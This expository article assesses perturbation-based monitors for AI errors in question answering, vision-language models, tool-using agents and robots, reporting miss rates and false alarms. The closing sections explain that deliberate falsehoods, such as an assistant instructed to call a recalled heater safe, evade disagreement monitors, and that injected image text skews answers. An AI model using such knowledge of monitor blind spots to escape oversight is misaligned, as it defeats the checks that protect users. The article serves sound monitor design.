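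A dependable monitor has to raise the alarm before harm occurs, for example before an agent deletes a database. Its miss rate, the share of wrong outputs it lets through, has to stay low on tasks unlike those engineers used to set its threshold. It has to be cheap and fast enough that the operator leaves it on. The operator also has to know which failures the monitor misses, so that other checks can cover them.

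A single question is the easiest case to monitor. The monitor can hold back the answer while the model answers a few rewordings in parallel, so it can act before the answer is released, and the extra compute is predictable. Its miss rate depends on whether rewording the question mainly changes wrong answers.

### Rewording questions to recent language models

In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues tested 13 models on paraphrased questions. They kept a paraphrase only if two separate automatic checks found that it had the same meaning as the original. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs of originals and paraphrases agreed that the meanings matched in 92% to 98% of cases. The models ran without random sampling, so any change in an answer came from the wording.

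The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, one of the newest models in the study. A question has conflicting results if, for example, the model answers one version correctly and another wrongly.

| Questions | Correct, original wording | Correct, average over wordings | Questions with conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
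| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

Accuracy changed little, but results for individual questions changed often. A monitor that flagged these changes would raise many false alarms. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 got only 6% of the original questions wrong, but 15% had conflicting results, so at least three in five of the questions with conflicting results had a correct original answer.

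On SimpleQA, missed errors are the larger problem. GPT-4.1 had the same result (correct, wrong or unanswered) on every wording for 70.3% of the questions. At most 38.3% can have been correct every time, so at least 32% were wrong every time or unanswered every time. That is more than half of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Two different wrong answers count as the same result here, so a monitor that compares the answers themselves might catch some of these.

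Larger models in the Qwen 3 family and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, but neither size nor reasoning eliminated the inconsistency. GPT-6.2 Astra is much newer than any model in the study and may change its answers less often. Greater consistency alone would not make disagreement a better monitor, because a higher share of the remaining errors may be stable, as Tan and colleagues found in larger models.

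Correct answers can also be fragile in newer open-weight models. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, changed the numbers in mathematics problems but kept the solution steps the same. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 12 to 26 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, Gemma4 and GPT-OSS, but fell much less on two simpler data sets. Because changing the numbers also changes the right answer, a monitor using this method could not simply check whether the two answers match.

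### Small changes to images and questions

With vision-language models, a monitor can alter the image, the question or both. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026), for example, keeps the question fixed and makes only small changes to the image.

In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested whether stable answers are more often correct. They made 27 altered versions of each image, for example by shifting it a few pixels, cropping it or rotating it by 30 degrees. They also rephrased each question and translated it into 11 languages. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of all the original questions correctly, and 91% of the questions for which its answer stayed the same under every change.

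Their figures also make it possible to calculate roughly how a monitor would perform if it flagged every question with an unstable answer.

| Changes made | Questions flagged | Flagged answers that were correct | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 33% | 66% | 53% |
| Altered images | 29% | 56% | 60% |
| Both | 45% | 66% | 72% |
| Both, plus translation | 57% | 69% | 82% |

Answers that change are wrong more often than average, but most are still right. Checking every kind of change catches 82% of errors, but a person would have to review more than half of all answers. Altering images catches more errors than rephrasing, with fewer flags. However, stability under image changes also correlates strongly with the model's confidence (0.76, against 0.28 for rephrasing), so confidence may already reveal many of the same errors.

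Closed models were no more stable. Shifting the image by up to 16 pixels changed at least one answer for 19% of images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash was right from the stability of smaller open models. At their chosen cut-off, 92% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 82% of all Gemini's answers. The classifier accepted 40% of Gemini's correct answers, compared with only 21% when Gemini's own confidence was used instead. An engineer could therefore run the altered copies on a small local model instead of paying for many calls to a large one. However, the classifier needs labelled answers from the large model, and it may mostly have learned which questions are hard.

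An answer can also be stable because the model did not use the image. According to a summary on pslhub, a patient-safety website, six flagship models often answered medical questions correctly even after researchers removed the image.

### Re-running an agent's task

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching a database, calling a tool or writing to a customer. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an agent's uncertainty over the whole run, not just the final answer. The obvious way to apply a perturbation signal is to reword the task, rerun the agent from the start and compare the results.

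Comparing an agent's run with altered copies takes a lot of computation. For a 50-step run, five copies add about 250 steps. The copies also need a simulated environment, because otherwise an agent that handles refunds might issue the same refund six times.

Runs also differ for harmless reasons. One may look up a customer before checking a flight, and another afterwards. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) measured such differences with five models on customer-service and other tool-use tasks. Each model ran each task once without random sampling and three more times with it, always from the same prompt. On the customer-service tasks, the action sequences of two successful runs were only 74% alike on average, yet a second language model judged that 95% of these pairs had reached the same outcome.

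The table shows how well several signals separated successful runs from failed ones. The AUROCs are averages over the models and data sets.

| Signal | Extra runs | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between actions | 3 | 0.705 |
| Model's assessment of its own run | 0 | 0.691 |
| Agreement between outcomes, according to a second model | 3 | 0.686 |
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0.628 |
| Agreement between final messages | 3 | 0.603 |

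Repeating the task three times and measuring agreement between the actions was hardly better than asking the model once whether it had succeeded. The comparison also favours agreement, because the average uses the best of four agreement scores for each model and data set but only the better of two self-assessments.

An even simpler baseline is the number of turns in a run, since failed runs tend to be longer. On the three customer-service data sets, the turn count had an average AUROC of 0.66. Agreement between outcomes did slightly better, at 0.68, but required three extra runs.

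Agreement is especially misleading when an agent usually fails. The second model classified 40% of pairs of failed customer-service runs as having reached the same outcome. GPT-4o mini succeeded on only 11% of the telecom tasks. The AUROC for agreement between outcomes on those tasks was 0.34, which means agreement was usually higher on the tasks it failed than on those it completed.

These scores also come too late to prevent harm, because they require finished runs. A monitor could instead estimate confidence at each step, but accurate estimates for the steps do not determine the chance that the whole run succeeds. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each right 95% of the time, and any error makes the run fail. If the errors are independent, 36% of runs succeed. If all the errors fall in the same runs, 95% succeed, and if every run contains exactly one error, none do.

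Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, call this a failure of step calibration to "compose". They tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all stages also hid overconfidence at the later ones. They argue that a monitor should ultimately estimate whether stepping in now would change the outcome, and that even a perfect estimate of the chance of failure does not show this.

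### Checking single steps

Perturbing only the important steps is much more practical than perturbing every step. The best candidates are actions that are hard to undo and easy to compare, such as deleting a file, granting access or paying a particular account. Before such an action, the monitor can keep the record of the run fixed, reword the instruction and ask for the next action again without carrying it out. If a 50-step run has three such actions and the monitor rewords the instruction five times for each, it adds 15 calls, compared with 250 if it did this at every step.

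This solves the problems of timing and cost, but there is little evidence that it detects errors well. Bouchard and Chauhan tried a version without rewording on the airline tasks. They froze each GPT-4o mini run before every action and sampled the next action five times. Agreement among the five samples predicted the run's success with an AUROC of at most 0.588. The test had only 50 tasks. The run's success is also an imperfect measure of whether a single step was right, because an agent can recover from a bad step.

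Security decisions with fixed options are a more direct test of rewording. *SecJev* (2026) tested models of four sizes on 1,400 pairs of original and paraphrased questions. Between 95% and 98% of the answers stayed the same, so a disagreement monitor would rarely raise an alarm. Depending on the model's size, paraphrasing made 15 to 38 correct answers wrong, and a monitor would flag those correct originals too. On one task, however, a 9-billion-parameter model gave the same answer for only 77% of the pairs, although its accuracy changed by one percentage point. An engineer therefore has to measure the alarm rate separately for each kind of decision.

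Ordinary paraphrases can also fail to reveal a general bias towards one answer. A model biased towards "no" may answer "no" to both "Is it wise to use this tool?" and "Is it unwise to use this tool?" These answers contradict each other, but rewording only the first question would not reveal the contradiction.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) measured how strong the case for acting had to be before a model would act. Under each of five ordinary rewordings, at least 15 of 16 models kept a cautious leaning. But only seven kept their leaning under all three versions that reversed the question. A monitor for decisions about whether to act should therefore include reversed questions and translate the answers back before comparing them.

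### Robots

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It has to choose the next movement quickly, and a failed attempt may break something, so delay matters more than for a chatbot.

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, averaged a robot model's confidence across rewordings of its instruction. A language model wrote 20 versions of each instruction, such as "Lift the black bowl" for "Pick up the black bowl". The robot's model calculated the probability of its chosen movement under each version, and the researchers used the average as the estimated chance of completing the task. The robot still followed the original instruction.

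The averaged estimate was available before the robot moved, and it reduced ECE in five of six comparisons, by up to about 40%. The largest reductions were for OpenVLA, while ECE rose slightly for MolmoAct. The Brier score generally improved less than ECE, so averaging probably corrected the overall level of confidence more than it helped separate successes from failures. Zollo and Zemel tested only simulated robots on mostly familiar tasks, and they list unfamiliar conditions as future work.

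They also found a conflict between early warning and accuracy, since waiting for a better estimate may delay the warning until after an accident. With the original instruction alone, the confidence estimates improved until the robot was about halfway through the task, then levelled off or got worse. A robot that has knocked over a bottle can still assign high confidence to its next movement, even though it can no longer complete the task.

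*SAFE* (2025) tested failure detectors on tasks absent from their training data. Its own detector is a small network trained on the robot model's hidden features from successful and failed attempts. The signal closest to disagreement was the variance of ten movements sampled from the same input. The table gives average AUROCs over four combinations of model and simulator.

| Signal | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
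|---|---|---|
| Small trained network | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| Distance between features, cosine | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| Distance between features, Mahalanobis | 0.803 | 0.675 |
| Variance of ten sampled movements | 0.713 | 0.708 |

Variance was the weakest signal on familiar tasks but hardly got worse on unfamiliar ones, where it beat one of the two distance measures. This makes sense because variance does not depend on examples from the familiar tasks. The trained network was better on both kinds of task and added less than a millisecond. Sampling ten movements made the two models the researchers timed 1.5 and 2.2 times slower.

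The alarm also needs a threshold, which *SAFE* sets with conformal prediction, using successful attempts at familiar tasks. The resulting guarantee limits false alarms during successful attempts but not missed failures, and it may not hold on unfamiliar tasks.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to compare plans without extra samples. Suppose a robot plans ten movements, carries out five and then plans again from a new camera image, which in effect serves as the altered copy. The last five movements of the old plan cover the same period as the first five of the new one, so the two should roughly match. The method divides any mismatch by the length of the planned movement, so a 2 cm mismatch scores 0.1 if the movement covers 20 cm, but 1.0 if it covers only 2 cm.

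Successful robots sometimes change their plans too, so the method smooths the score by giving the old value a weight of 0.9 and the new mismatch a weight of 0.1. This reduces false alarms but delays real ones. If the mismatch jumps from zero to a constant level, the smoothed score takes seven plans to reach half that level.

A robot that smoothly carries a cup to the wrong place may keep making consistent plans. *VLA-FAIL* therefore also measures how far the model's hidden features are from those in its training data, and raises an alarm if either signal is too high. The table shows results for one model on three real-world tasks, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. A value of 1 means some threshold catches every failure without a false alarm.

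| Task | Consistency of plans | Distance between features | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Cups | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Drawer | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The better single signal depends on the task, but the combination did fairly well on all three tasks. The study's competing methods needed 32 samples and were too slow to run in real time.

### Error and intent

A model may give a false answer because it lacks the right information, or because an instruction or a goal learned in training favours that answer. Suppose a shop instructs its assistant to tell customers that a recalled heater is safe. Ten customers who ask about the heater in different words may all get the same false answer, because the instruction applies however they phrase the question. The disagreement score would then be zero, as it would be if all ten had got the same correct answer.

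The level of disagreement is therefore not evidence of whether a model is being honest or deceptive. High disagreement may only mean that the model lacks the facts and guesses differently each time.

Instructions printed in an image can easily produce wrong answers. When Rosenfeld and colleagues printed *Answer "No"* across images and asked questions whose correct answer was "yes", accuracy fell from 73% to 52%. Shifting such an image by two pixels would leave the words readable, so the wrong answer would probably remain.

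Studies that grade answers only as right or wrong do not separate mistakes from deliberate falsehoods, so a high AUROC on ordinary mistakes does not show that a monitor would detect deliberate falsehoods. To look for intent, an investigator has to change the possible reason for the falsehood, for example by removing the shop's instruction. If the answer then changes, the instruction probably caused the falsehood. But the investigator needs some idea of the reason first, and removing an instruction is not a harmless change to the input.

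### Where perturbation signals are most useful

The strongest argument for perturbation signals is that they need little access to the model. According to *Consistency and Uncertainty* (2024), a method for deciding when a closed vision-language model should not answer needs to work without the model's hidden features, a separate validation set or many calls to train a selector. A simple disagreement score meets all these conditions, although choosing a threshold with a known miss rate still requires labelled errors.

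This matters most for a company that uses another company's model through an interface. It cannot train a detector on the model's hidden features and may not receive token probabilities. If it also has no labelled errors from its own users, disagreement between rewordings is one of the few signals it can compute from the first day. Another is the model's assessment of its own answer, which needs only one extra call, so the company should compare the two before committing to pay for several rewordings.

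Disagreement can also supplement other checks. Agreement does not show that an answer is right, as DNV's *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* also points out. A useful second check should therefore draw on other information.

Suppose two checks each catch 60% of errors and flag 5% of correct outputs. If they work independently, raising an alarm when either one fires catches 84% of errors and flags about 10% of correct outputs. If they catch exactly the same errors, the second check catches no additional errors. The same model's confidence is a poor second check to combine with disagreement, because it also tends to miss errors that the model repeats every time. A search of a trusted database is a better choice, because its results can contradict a repeated answer.
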